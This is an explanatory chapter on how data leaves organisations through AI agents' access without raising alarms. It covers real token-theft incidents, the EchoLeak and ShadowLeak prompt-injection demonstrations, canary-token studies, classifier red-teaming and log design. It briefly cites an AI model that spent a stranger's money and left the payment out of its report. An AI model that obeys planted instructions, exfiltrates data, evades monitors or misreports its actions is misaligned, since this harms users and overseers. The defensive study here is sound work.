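The developer also checked that the responses came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. This suggested that they came from the real service, but it had no bearing on whether the agent should obey them. The office assistant could face the same problem even if the firm had limited its web requests to a single courier. The limit would block requests to other sites, but the courier could still ask for more than the delivery requires, and the assistant would have to recognise that.

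## Quiet exfiltration: why data can leave without an alarm

If the developer's agent had answered Alibaba Cloud, it would have sent his login name and the location of his code to a service he already used, over a properly certified connection. Anyone monitoring his network would have seen a customer contacting his cloud provider.

That would still have been exfiltration, even if the developer's agent had permission to make the transfer, because the developer hadn't authorised it. A data thief also takes only a copy. The victim still has every record, so somebody has to notice the transfer itself to detect the theft.

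### Three meanings of "quiet"

People call a theft of data quiet for three different reasons, and each causes a different problem.

**The user sees nothing wrong.** The fake Postmark tool delivered each email to the right person and reported success.

Many companies run software that watches for suspicious activity and alerts a security team. If it sends no alert, the dwell time (how long the compromise goes undetected) grows until somebody finds the theft another way.

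**No usable record exists.** A log may omit the name of the file the agent opened, or the company may have deleted the log by the time anyone looks. The company then can't work out what it lost or whom to warn, even after it discovers the theft.

A theft can go unnoticed even if it leaves a record. Suppose the office assistant emails the customer records to a stranger at three in the morning. The employee is asleep and no alert fires, but the mail server probably logs the recipient and the time. The firm could learn what happened within minutes if it had a reason to look.

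Security software usually has to detect theft by signs that tend to accompany it, such as a break-in, an unfamiliar destination or a long list of card numbers in an outgoing message. It can examine only the traffic and logs available to it. A theft that uses an agent's access may show none of these signs, or may happen on another company's computers.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, which stores customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. An intruder stole the tokens and used them to export data from the companies' Salesforce accounts. A Google analyst estimated that over 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce spoke of "a small number of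 customers". The higher figure may include organisations whose tokens the intruder could have used but didn't.

The dates below come mainly from Google's threat researchers, the security notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center* page, and Cloudflare, an internet security company that was one of the victims.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Earliest activity that investigators found |
| March to June | The intruder downloads code from Salesloft's GitHub account and explores its systems |
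| Not published | The intruder enters Drift's cloud environment and takes customers' tokens |
| 8 August | Exports from Salesforce accounts begin |
| 9 August | The intruder reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 12 August | The intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | The intruder exports Cloudflare's support cases |
| 18 August | Last date Google gives for the exports, which may have gone on longer |
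| 19 August | Salesloft issues its first alert |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms the access to email |

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the intruder mainly wanted passwords and keys to other systems. People often paste these into support requests, and the intruder searched the exported text for them.

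Cloudflare (2025) gives the most detailed account of a single theft. The intruder logged in on the evening of 12 August and took some case data the next day. On 14 August they spent hours counting records and studying how the support team worked. They also looked up Salesforce's limits on automated requests, which Cloudflare thinks they wanted to stay within to avoid detection. After about two inactive days, they returned to check the number of cases. On 17 August they exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished.

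Deleting the job removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare rebuilt the sequence, often to the second, from the logs that remained. Larsen and colleagues likewise found that the intruder had deleted query jobs at other victims without affecting the logs. The theft therefore left a good record, even though no alarm had prompted Cloudflare's staff to respond. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign of misuse.

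Cloudflare missed the theft even though it has its own threat-intelligence team. The intruder used a valid token belonging to a tool that Cloudflare itself had connected to Salesforce. The data went straight from Salesforce to the intruder, so it never had to cross Cloudflare's network, where the company could most easily have inspected it. Cloudflare says logs of traffic between two outside services can be difficult to capture.

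According to Salesloft, genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of internet addresses. The intruder used valid tokens from other addresses. This was one fairly clear sign of the intrusion, but only someone who knew the expected addresses and checked connections against them would have noticed it.

Salesloft first announced that it had "detected a security issue", without explaining what it had noticed. By September, it still hadn't explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account, CyberScoop reported. Salesloft also said in its early notices that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. That was wrong, because the intruder had used Drift's email tokens on 9 August, which Google confirmed 19 days later.

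### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

The breach at Vercel started when an employee approved an AI product's access on a consent screen. In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents built documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An optional feature let the agents act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but the settings on Google Workspace, Vercel's email and document service, appear to have let the employee grant this access.

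| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Context.ai releases the office suite |
| Not published | A Vercel employee signs up and grants "Allow All" |
| About February 2026 | Password-stealing software infects Context.ai |
| March 2026 | Context.ai finds an intruder in its cloud environment and shuts the environment down |
| By the shutdown | The intruder takes users' OAuth tokens |
| Not published | The intruder uses a token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace |
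| 19 April 2026 | Vercel names an outside AI tool as the origin of its breach, and Context.ai says that tokens were probably stolen |
| 22 April 2026 | Vercel reports more affected customer accounts |
| 16 October 2026 | Vercel closes the incident |

The February date comes from the security vendor Trend Micro, and the others from the two companies. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached an internal environment. There the intruder read customers' environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs, which often include passwords and keys. The intruder got the ones that customers had not marked as sensitive, which Vercel's system could turn back into plain text.

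Context.ai found the intruder in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, and informed one customer it had identified as affected. It learned about the stolen tokens only in April, through further checks of its own and information from Vercel. A company can therefore detect and respond to a break-in without knowing what the intruder took. Shutting down the environment also wouldn't have cancelled a stolen token, because a copy works until it expires or someone revokes it.

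How Vercel discovered the breach is less clear. Underhill (2026), in *Vercel Confirms Security Incident as Threat Actor Claims Stolen Data for Sale*, reports that the company confirmed the breach after somebody claimed to be selling its data. The sales offer may have led to the discovery, or Vercel may already have been investigating. Vercel's logs included records of when someone read an environment variable, and a wider search of those logs turned up a small number of additional victims.

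In both cases the intruders abused the agent's access, not its model. Ordinary software holding the same tokens would have been just as useful to them. The AI mattered because it gave people a reason to create the tokens. Mandiant, the Google-owned company that investigated both breaches, takes a similar view of breaches in general. It writes in its annual report, *M-Trends 2026*, that it does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI (Kutscher, 2026).

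Both cases show compromise and exfiltration, and the Vercel case also shows how much access a single click can grant. Neither shows an agent gradually gaining access because it had worked well.

### How long the intruders had

Dwell time depends on whose compromise we measure, and from when:

| What the intruder had compromised | Start | Discovery | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft's systems | 22 March 2025 | 19 August 2025 | 150 days |
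| Salesforce accounts of Drift customers | 8 August 2025 | 19 August 2025 | 11 days |
| Cloudflare's Salesforce account | 12 August 2025 | 23 August 2025 | 11 days |
| Google Workspace email | 9 August 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 19 days |
| Context.ai tokens, including the one used against Vercel | February or March 2026 | By 19 April 2026 | About 3 to 11 weeks |

These are estimates from published dates. Salesloft may have noticed something before 19 August, and Google may have found the email access before confirming it. The range for Context.ai is wide because the company says only that the theft happened before it shut the environment down. The estimate is eleven weeks if the intruder took the tokens as soon as the infection began, and three weeks if the intruder took them at the end of March. The intruder may have spent much less time inside Vercel itself, but Vercel hasn't published the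 date of the first login.

The median dwell time across Mandiant's investigations in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to Kutscher. The dwell time in the Drift case could be slightly shorter than that or more than ten times as long, depending on the row.

A short dwell time can still lead to a large loss. Cloudflare's main export took about 200 seconds, so an alert an hour later would have been too late to stop it. But the intruder had first logged in four and a half days earlier. An alert about that login would have been far more useful than one about the export, even though the login did no visible harm.

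### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

In each of two demonstrations from 2025, by contrast, researchers used a single email to get the assistant itself to collect private data and send it out, without the user clicking on anything.

Researchers at the startup Aim Security found the first, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, Copilot's answer wouldn't have mentioned the email, and the leak would have looked to the user like a broken link or image. One of Aim's founders told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the user couldn't trace what had happened.

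A security team would have had slightly more evidence. The hostile email would have been in the mailbox, though it looked like normal business correspondence. The outgoing request went to a Microsoft address that Copilot's security rules already approved, and a Microsoft service passed it on, so a firm that blocked unfamiliar websites would have seen ordinary traffic between Microsoft services.

Reddy and Gujral compared possible defences and expect that scanning outgoing traffic for personal data and suspicious addresses would not have stopped the leak. They based this judgement on published accounts and ran no experiments.

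Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May, and then repaired the service on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Aim's founder told Goldman that five months was very long for a repair of this kind, and that it took so long partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about a new type of flaw.

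Microsoft, which operates the service, said that no customers were affected. It was better placed to check than any customer, but customers have little way to confirm the claim. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but the researchers are the only people known to have used it.

The security company Radware found ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a mode in which the agent reads many sources and writes a report. It affected users who had connected Deep Research to Gmail. The data left directly from OpenAI's servers, so a company's own defences could not detect the theft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the user's own application made the outgoing request, so the firm's network could have carried a trace of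 it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes, a little more cautiously, that the transfer might not appear in records from the user's browser or the company's computers. The hostile email would still have been in the inbox, but nothing on the company's side would have connected it to a theft. OpenAI may have had a record of the outgoing request, since its servers made it.

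Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and Radware published its findings on 18 September. Radware sells security products, but OpenAI's fix is good evidence that the flaw was real. No victims are known in this case either.

The EchoLeak and ShadowLeak demonstrations show that a steered assistant could send data out with hardly any trace on the customer's side, at least with the products of early 2025. In the Drift and Vercel thefts, criminals stole data through access that people had given to agents. None of the four cases involved both a steered assistant and a real victim.

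### Filters that miss the text and logs that blur the actor

Companies also use data-loss prevention tools, which scan outgoing messages for patterns such as a sixteen-digit card number or the word "confidential". These tools work best when data leaves in its original form, but a language model can reword it. A sentence saying that the firm's biggest customer pays a third less than everyone else could be valuable to a competitor, yet it contains no pattern for a filter to match. The firm could flag every message that mentions a customer, but half of the employee's mail is about customers, so she would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

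Rewording is the least documented reason that alarms fail. The Drift intruder was able to export the text of Cloudflare's support cases unchanged because the export didn't pass through a Cloudflare filter. Rewording would matter more if a thief had to send data out through an assistant's ordinary email.

Even complete logs can fail if they don't separate the agent's actions from the user's. Suppose the office assistant uses the employee's token. If it reads 20,000 customer records at night, the log shows that she read them. An investigator might suspect her, or assume she was preparing a report, before considering the assistant.

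The Drift case was easier in this respect because Drift connected to Salesforce under its own account. Larsen and colleagues could tell victims to review what that account had done. At Vercel the intruder took over an employee's account, so investigators had to distinguish the intruder's actions from the employee's.

Audit logs can also fail to show that an AI assistant read a particular file. In 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log properly recording it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes this as access without a log entry. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the log recorded the interaction but not the file's name.

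Because of the fault in Copilot's logs, a company investigating a leak would have known that someone used Copilot but not which file it opened. Microsoft reportedly fixed the fault on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers, so a company that relied on those logs might not know that its older logs had gaps. There is no evidence that a thief used the fault.

Companies also delete old logs. Kutscher describes 90 days as a standard retention period and warns that it leaves companies unable to see how a long intrusion started. A company that discovered the Salesloft intrusion on 19 August and kept logs for 90 days could have looked back only to 21 May, two months after the intrusion began. Mandiant dated the start to 22 March, so some older records evidently survived.

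The cases compare as follows:

| Case | Did the user see anything? | Did an alert fire? | Was there a usable record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Apparently not | Not in time at Cloudflare; Salesloft detected a problem by 19 August | Yes, despite the deleted jobs |
| Vercel and Context.ai | Apparently not | Context.ai detected the break-in but not the token theft; unclear at Vercel | Yes, at Vercel |
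| EchoLeak (demonstration) | At most a broken link or image | Copilot's built-in defences failed to stop it | Little for the customer; unclear at Microsoft |
| ShadowLeak (demonstration) | No | Unlikely on the customer's side | Probably none of the transfer for the customer; unclear at OpenAI |
| Copilot audit fault (no known theft) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Incomplete, because the file's name was missing |

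Both real thefts left usable records, possibly because thieves find it hard to avoid leaving them. But a theft that leaves no record is much less likely to become public, so the table would look much the same even if such thefts were common.

### Why known cases can't show how many go unnoticed

The public record includes only cases that somebody found. If companies eventually discover half of all thefts that use an agent's access, the Drift and Vercel campaigns suggest that about two others remain undiscovered. If companies discover one in a hundred, the number is about 198. The two known cases are equally compatible with both rates, so we can't tell from them which is closer to the truth.

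The cases that become public are also likely to be unusual. The Drift intruder may have targeted over 700 organisations. If each had only a 1% chance of noticing, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. A thief who took the customer records of one small firm, such as the one with the office assistant, would have only a 1% chance of being noticed. The Drift victims had similar defences, so their chances weren't really independent, but large campaigns are still much easier to discover than small ones.

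Dwell times have the same problem. If the victims of ten intrusions discovered five of them after 5, 10, 14, 20 and 30 days, and the other five continued undiscovered for months, the published median would be 14 days, because only discovered intrusions have an end date. The median for all ten would be more than 30 days. Mandiant's figures cover intrusions that victims discovered and hired it to investigate, so the true median is probably longer than the 14 days it reports, though nobody knows by how much.

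Many victims also depend on someone else to tell them about a breach. According to Kutscher, organisations first found the evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. In the other 48%, they presumably heard from an outsider. Cloudflare heard from its vendors, and Context.ai needed information from Vercel. Some of these companies might never have known otherwise.

None of this shows that hidden theft is common. Thieves often give themselves away when they sell stolen data, demand a ransom or try a stolen password, so a theft can become public even if it set off no alarm. This is less likely when the thief only wants to read the data. In Mandiant's cases of espionage and of North Korean workers who had obtained IT jobs, the median dwell time was 122 days.

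Investigators can find some hidden compromises by searching for them without waiting for an alarm. When Vercel widened its log review, it also found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to the April breach and did not appear to have started on Vercel's systems. It contacted those customers too. But investigators can't tell from such a search how much they missed. Researchers need to know how many thefts took place to estimate the share that goes unnoticed, and the most reliable way to know is to stage the thefts themselves.

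## Detection: what gives a compromised agent away

Researchers have tested detection, which means noticing a compromise or theft in time to respond. In some tests, they insert artificial attacks into records of real work and check whether software flags them. In others, they plant fake secrets where a thief might find them and wait for someone to use one.

Prevention makes an action fail whether or not anyone notices the attempt. If the office assistant has no outlet, it can't send the customer records to a stranger. Forensic work reconstructs what happened once somebody knows there is a problem. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare's staff did this well, but the company's detection had failed.

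One program can do several of these jobs. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode both detects dangerous commands and blocks them.

### Five signals and the records behind them

Suppose a hostile email leads the office assistant to collect customer records and send them to a stranger. Five things could give it away, and each depends on a different record:

| Signal | What might look wrong | Record it needs |
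|---|---|---|
| What the agent read | It opened 20,000 customer records for a job about one parcel | Which files and records each tool call opened |
| What it did | It ran a long search and then wrote to someone new | Every tool call in order, with its details and time |
| Where the data went | Nobody at the firm has ever written to this address | The final destination of each message and web request |
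| Whether the action fits the request | The employee asked about a delivery, but the reply has a spreadsheet attached | The request, the outside text the agent had read, and the action, stored together |
| Whether planted data turned up elsewhere | Mail arrives at an address that exists only in a fake customer record | A list of the planted items and where the firm put each one |

The agent's reads are the earliest of these signals, and an alert about them can arrive before any data leaves. But large reads are often legitimate, since a task like preparing a monthly sales report also requires reading every customer's records.

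Data's destination is easier to judge. Anthropic has its classifier check whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before Claude sends code there, because the same command can be routine or a leak depending on the destination. This check would do little against EchoLeak, which used an approved Microsoft address. Where logs are kept also matters, since only a log outside the fake Postmark tool could have shown the hidden copies it sent.

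An action that doesn't fit the request is the signal closest to the definition of compromise, because it suggests the agent may be serving someone else. It is also the hardest signal to check automatically. When a thief uses a stolen token, there is no request to compare the action with, but the missing request can itself be a clue. If the firm's systems attach a task number to everything the assistant does, an export without one stands out.

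### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, and 10 of those calls exfiltrate data. A detector catches 90% of the exfiltrating calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so under 1% of its alerts are real.

If *π* is the share of calls that are thefts, *c* the share of thefts the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless calls it flags, then:

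share of alerts that are real = *πc* / (*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When thefts are this rare, the share of alerts that are real depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, *f*. Even if a detector caught all 10 thefts, 99% of its alerts would be false. For half of the alerts to be real, a detector that caught 9 of the thefts could raise only 9 false alarms, a rate of about 9 in a million.

A rate that low is hard even to measure. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run about 333,000 harmless calls without a false alarm to be reasonably sure the rate was that low.

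Reviewing 1,009 alerts a day at five minutes each would take 84 hours, the work of more than ten full-time people. The reviewers would see about 111 false alerts for every real one, so they would have the same reason to stop reading them as people who face constant approval prompts.

The 10 thefts are an assumption, since nobody knows the real number. The problem is smaller for a small firm whose assistant makes 500 calls a day. The same detector would raise a false alert every two days, and someone could investigate each one. But if thieves struck once in three years, that person would investigate nearly 550 false alerts for one theft, and might be checking less carefully by then.

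### Whole sessions and combined signals

The company could judge whole sessions instead of single calls. Suppose the million calls make up 20,000 sessions of 50 calls, and 10 of the sessions include a theft. It could also raise an alert only when two detectors agree. The table shows what each change would do:

| Method | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
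| Judge each call | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Judge each session, with the same error rates | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Require two independent detectors to agree on a call | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Require two detectors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |

Judging whole sessions instead of individual calls reduces false alerts because there are fewer sessions, but only if the detector wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless sessions. If it flags every session that contains a flagged call, and each session has 50 calls, it would wrongly flag 4.9% of harmless sessions, or about 975 a day.

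Judging a whole session can improve detection only because it contains more evidence than a single action. An AI office assistant often reads customer records and sends mail, but it has much less reason to read a stranger's email, open every customer record and then write to a new address. Waiting until the session ends would be too late to stop the theft, so the detector would have to judge the session so far each time the assistant is about to send something.

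Checking whether detectors agree works very well if their mistakes are unrelated, but often they are related. For example, a harmless monthly sales report might trigger one alert for reading too many records and another for running at an odd hour. Mistakes are more likely to be unrelated when one detector uses a log of what the assistant read and the other uses a log from the mail server than when two rules are applied to the same log.

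### Secrets planted in two million prompts

Canary tokens avoid most of the base-rate problem. A canary token is a planted link or credential with no legitimate use, so harmless activity should almost never set it off. This keeps *f* in the formula close to zero, so most alerts are real even if thefts are very rare.

In November, HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, reported a large trial of this method in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Between July and November, Dragos sent about two million prompts seeded with canary tokens to widely used AI services. Each prompt carried unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

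The planted keys led Dragos to intruders who were stealing data at three inference providers, companies that run AI models for other businesses. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. None of the companies knew about the intruders until Dragos told them.

According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), each key from the largest breach was sent in exactly one request to one provider, so when somebody used a key, Dragos could tell which provider had leaked it and when the request had gone out. A couple of hundred keys had gone to this provider during a few short periods in late October, and the intruder had taken all of them.

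Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the intruder must have been copying traffic as it arrived. A single rented server used secrets from two of the providers, which suggests that one intruder had broken into both.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many such providers, removed three of them after the study. It also withdrew 125 endpoints (entry points to particular models), some as a precaution, from its "zero data retention" option, under which a provider is not supposed to store prompts. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the study found no breach of OpenRouter itself and that the company is adapting the method for regular checks.

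These intruders broke into providers, so the study doesn't show that anyone took over an agent or that an agent had gradually gained access. It still matters to people who use agents. If an outside company hosts the office assistant's model, every email and record the assistant reads goes to that company as part of the model's input. Data leaves the firm this way from the first question about the staff handbook, and the firm's list of permissions doesn't show it.

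An agent did play a part in a related leak at the provider Together AI, which told customers in *Security event* (2026) that some of their prompts from June and July had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a coding agent put a credential in a public code repository, and an intruder used it to download stored samples of the prompts. The samples included five fake credentials that security researchers had planted. The agent had made a mistake but was not compromised. It isn't clear whether this leak was one of Dragos's three breaches.

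### What a planted secret can't show

The thieves in Dragos's study revealed themselves by trying the canary keys, in some cases within hours. A thief who only wanted to read the prompts would not have triggered an alert, so the absence of canary alerts is weak evidence that data is safe.

The office assistant's firm could add fake customers to its records, each with a monitored email address. Suppose a thief takes all 20,000 records but writes to only 1% of the customers. With 20 fake customers, the chance that at least one gets a message is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 200, it is about 87%. But the firm would have to leave these canaries out of its newsletter and sales figures, so that any use of them suggests a theft.

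A canary also gives only indirect evidence about the rest of the data. Dragos said the intruders almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers processed those requests alongside the planted ones. But the planted keys couldn't show whose requests were copied, or how many.

Use of a canary also does not always mean theft. In the study, an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos identified the AI company MiniMax as having exposed data from users who had opted out of storage.

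*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax gave a different explanation on 24 November. The company said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Apart from the opened links, it said it had found no sign of disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked. If this account is right, the canaries correctly detected that software had read and stored part of the prompts against customers' wishes, but nobody had stolen them.

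A planted key is better evidence of bad intent than a planted link, because scanners often open links but somebody has to choose to log in with a key. Agents weaken this evidence, because a stuck coding agent may try any password it finds, much like the model that paid from a stranger's wallet. An alert from a key planted inside the firm's own systems could therefore mean that an agent overreached rather than that it was compromised, and the firm would need the agent's log to tell which.

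Canaries can also reveal how long data is kept. According to The Hacker News, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had planted it in a prompt, and six devices opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy. It may have been staff looking into Dragos's report, but the prompt had still been kept for those 24 days.

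### Classifiers that judge each action

A classifier can catch a theft that no canary would reveal, because it evaluates the action itself rather than any later use of the stolen data. Apollo Research's tests of Claude Code's auto mode are useful because Apollo knew where every attack was.

The pilot lasted two weeks and used three collections of attacks, which covered broad failures, data exfiltration and other safety threats. Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public.

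Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. At those rates, a classifier that had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks would now miss 60 of those plus about 18 that it had previously caught. Its miss rate would fall from 12% to 7.8%, close to the overall drop from 12% to 7%. Since Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to the unseen attacks, the improvement probably extends beyond the examples that Apollo shared.

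Anthropic points out that neither figure is a miss rate for real traffic. The classifier may do better in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to beat it, but it could do worse against a capable thief. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of crude attacks and 30% of subtle ones. Its miss rate is 16% if the two are equally common, but rises to 30% if thieves learn to use only subtle ones.

The 7% also leaves out false alarms. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the strengthened classifier, so we can't work out what share of its blocks are justified. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. Some of those blocks probably stopped risky commands, but very few can have stopped data theft unless theft is far more common than people assume.

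False blocks do less harm than false alerts, because Claude usually finds another way to continue and no one has to investigate. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Programmers could evidently work with that rate, but the same rate in an alert system would mean 4,000 false alerts per million ordinary calls, which would overwhelm a security team.

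### Testing what is driving an action

A classifier can struggle when a harmless action and a malicious one look the same. The office assistant might open unread mail because the employee asked for a summary, or because a stranger's calendar invitation told it to. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, released in February and since revised, try to find the cause by replaying the decision without the suspicious text. Their system works like this:

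1. The agent receives a tool's result and proposes an action. AgentSentry holds the action back and saves the agent's current state.
2. It replaces the user's request with a question about whether the outside content is trying to direct the agent, and asks the model to identify the passages that do so.
3. It removes those passages, restores the user's request and has the model propose an action again. Nothing that the model proposes during a replay takes effect.
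4. If the original action disappears, the outside text was probably driving it. AgentSentry then continues the job with the cleaned text.

The main score compares how often the model proposes the action in each version:

score = (share of replays with the original text) − (share of replays with the cleaned text)

The researchers ran each version once, so the score is 1 if the action disappears and 0 if it survives. AgentSentry raises an alarm when the score is above zero and a similar comparison, using the question from step 2, also points to the removed passages. It can also raise an alarm when the outside text's influence grows over three successive tool results, or when the agent later proposes an action that an earlier replay linked to planted text.

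In one test, a user asked an agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained planted instructions to forward the user's unread mail. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and creating the lunch event, and it proposed both again when AgentSentry replayed the task without the planted text. It then proposed reading the unread mail but didn't do so in the replay, so AgentSentry blocked that action. The agent arranged the lunch without accessing the mail.

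The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo, a standard collection of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks:

| Model | Attack success with no defence (average of three attack types) | Successful attacks with AgentSentry | Harmless tasks in which AgentSentry intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0 of 949 | 2 of 97 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.9% | 0 of 949 | 5 of 97 |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 0 of 949 | 4 of 97 |

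None of the 949 attempted attacks succeeded, but the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as 0.39%. AttriGuard, the best competing defence for completing tasks under attack, let through 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks and intervened in more than 20% of harmless tasks. All three models are now old, and newer ones resist more attacks without a defence, so the benefit today would probably be smaller.

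A false-alarm rate of 2% to 5% would be too high if a person had to read every alert. It is workable for AgentSentry because the system repairs the input and continues the task. In one group of 560 attacked tasks, Qwen3-Max completed 92.3% without carrying out the attack when AgentSentry repaired the input, but only 55.4% when each alarm ended the task.

Zhang and colleagues also built 96 longer jobs, in which planted text had to survive many steps or pass through the agent's memory. In 48 of them, the attacker tried to change the recipient of a message, and 4 attempts succeeded. In the other 48, the attacker tried to make the agent send the right person a message containing data it should never have collected, and 7 attempts succeeded. When the researchers switched off the rule that tracks growing influence, 43 of these 48 succeeded. Over-collection is closer to quiet exfiltration than changing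 the recipient is, because the final action looks correct. A detector therefore also has to track what the agent read earlier.

Some attacks contain no instruction that a defense could remove. AgentSentry stopped 17 of 19 specially adapted attacks that had worked on an undefended agent. In the other two, the outside text presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. A replay can show that an action depends on a piece of text, but actions also depend on addresses in honest emails.

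The design assumes that the tools and software around the model are sound, so it would not have detected the hidden copies from the fake Postmark tool, or a thief who bypassed the agent with a stolen token. It also makes harmless jobs slower and more expensive. They took 38 seconds on average instead of 17 and used two and a half times as much text.

### Agents' identities and logs

All of these methods work better if the log separates the office assistant's actions from the employee's. If the assistant had its own identity, a log entry could show that the assistant opened a file on the employee's behalf for a particular task. The short-lived identities that Gekker and colleagues recommend would help, and any use of one after its task had ended would be suspicious.

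Separate identities also make canaries more informative. A firm with five agents could give each a different planted key, much as Dragos put each key in a single request, so a leaked key would point to one agent.

The software around the model should write the log, not the model. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's money left the payment out of its report, and a compromised agent is even less likely to report everything it did. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change the log, a restriction that is easy to overlook if the agent can run commands on the machine where the log is stored.

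A common way to make tampering visible is to chain the entries together. Each entry gets a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

*H* is a function whose result changes if any part of its input changes. An intruder who alters entry 500 also changes the fingerprint of entry 501 and of every later one. The intruder could recalculate them all, so the firm has to keep recent fingerprints on another system. The chain reveals changes but doesn't prevent someone from deleting the whole log, which is a reason to keep a second copy elsewhere. It also can't correct an entry that was false from the start, such as one in which a hostile tool reported the wrong recipient.

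Darktrace, which sells security software, describes a profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that organises AI risk under three headings: Secure, Defend and Thwart. The "Secure" part treats agents, prompts, data and suppliers as possible targets. A firm can use these headings to check that its security plan covers agents, but they don't specify which details an agent's log should contain or how long to keep them.

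### The case against logging everything

A complete log of the office assistant's work would contain the employee's mail, the customer records the assistant opened, and much of the employee's day. She and the customers might reasonably object to that. The log would also give a thief another source of private data.

Records that companies kept for practical purposes have already exposed their customers in new ways. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got into the company's systems in November through a flaw in the software that ran its models. The intruder retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents, and logs also exposed two customers' access keys. At Together AI, the intruder could download old prompts only because the company had kept samples for testing. MiniMax's security monitoring stored links from requests whose senders had asked the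 company not to retain their data.

But keeping no records would leave a firm unable to tell what it had lost. A reasonable compromise is to record which file the assistant opened, which tool it used, how much data it sent and where, and which task it was doing, but not the contents. These records are enough for four of the five signals, but judging the fifth, whether an action fits the request, usually requires the text. A detector could read the text when the assistant acts and delete it soon afterwards, unless the detector raises an alarm. The firm would then have less to steal, but an investigator who learned of a theft months later could not check what the assistant had read.

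Passwords and keys shouldn't be in the log in either case, since an investigator can identify a key from its last few characters. The firm should also keep the log where the assistant can't read it, or the assistant could send out the log's contents too.

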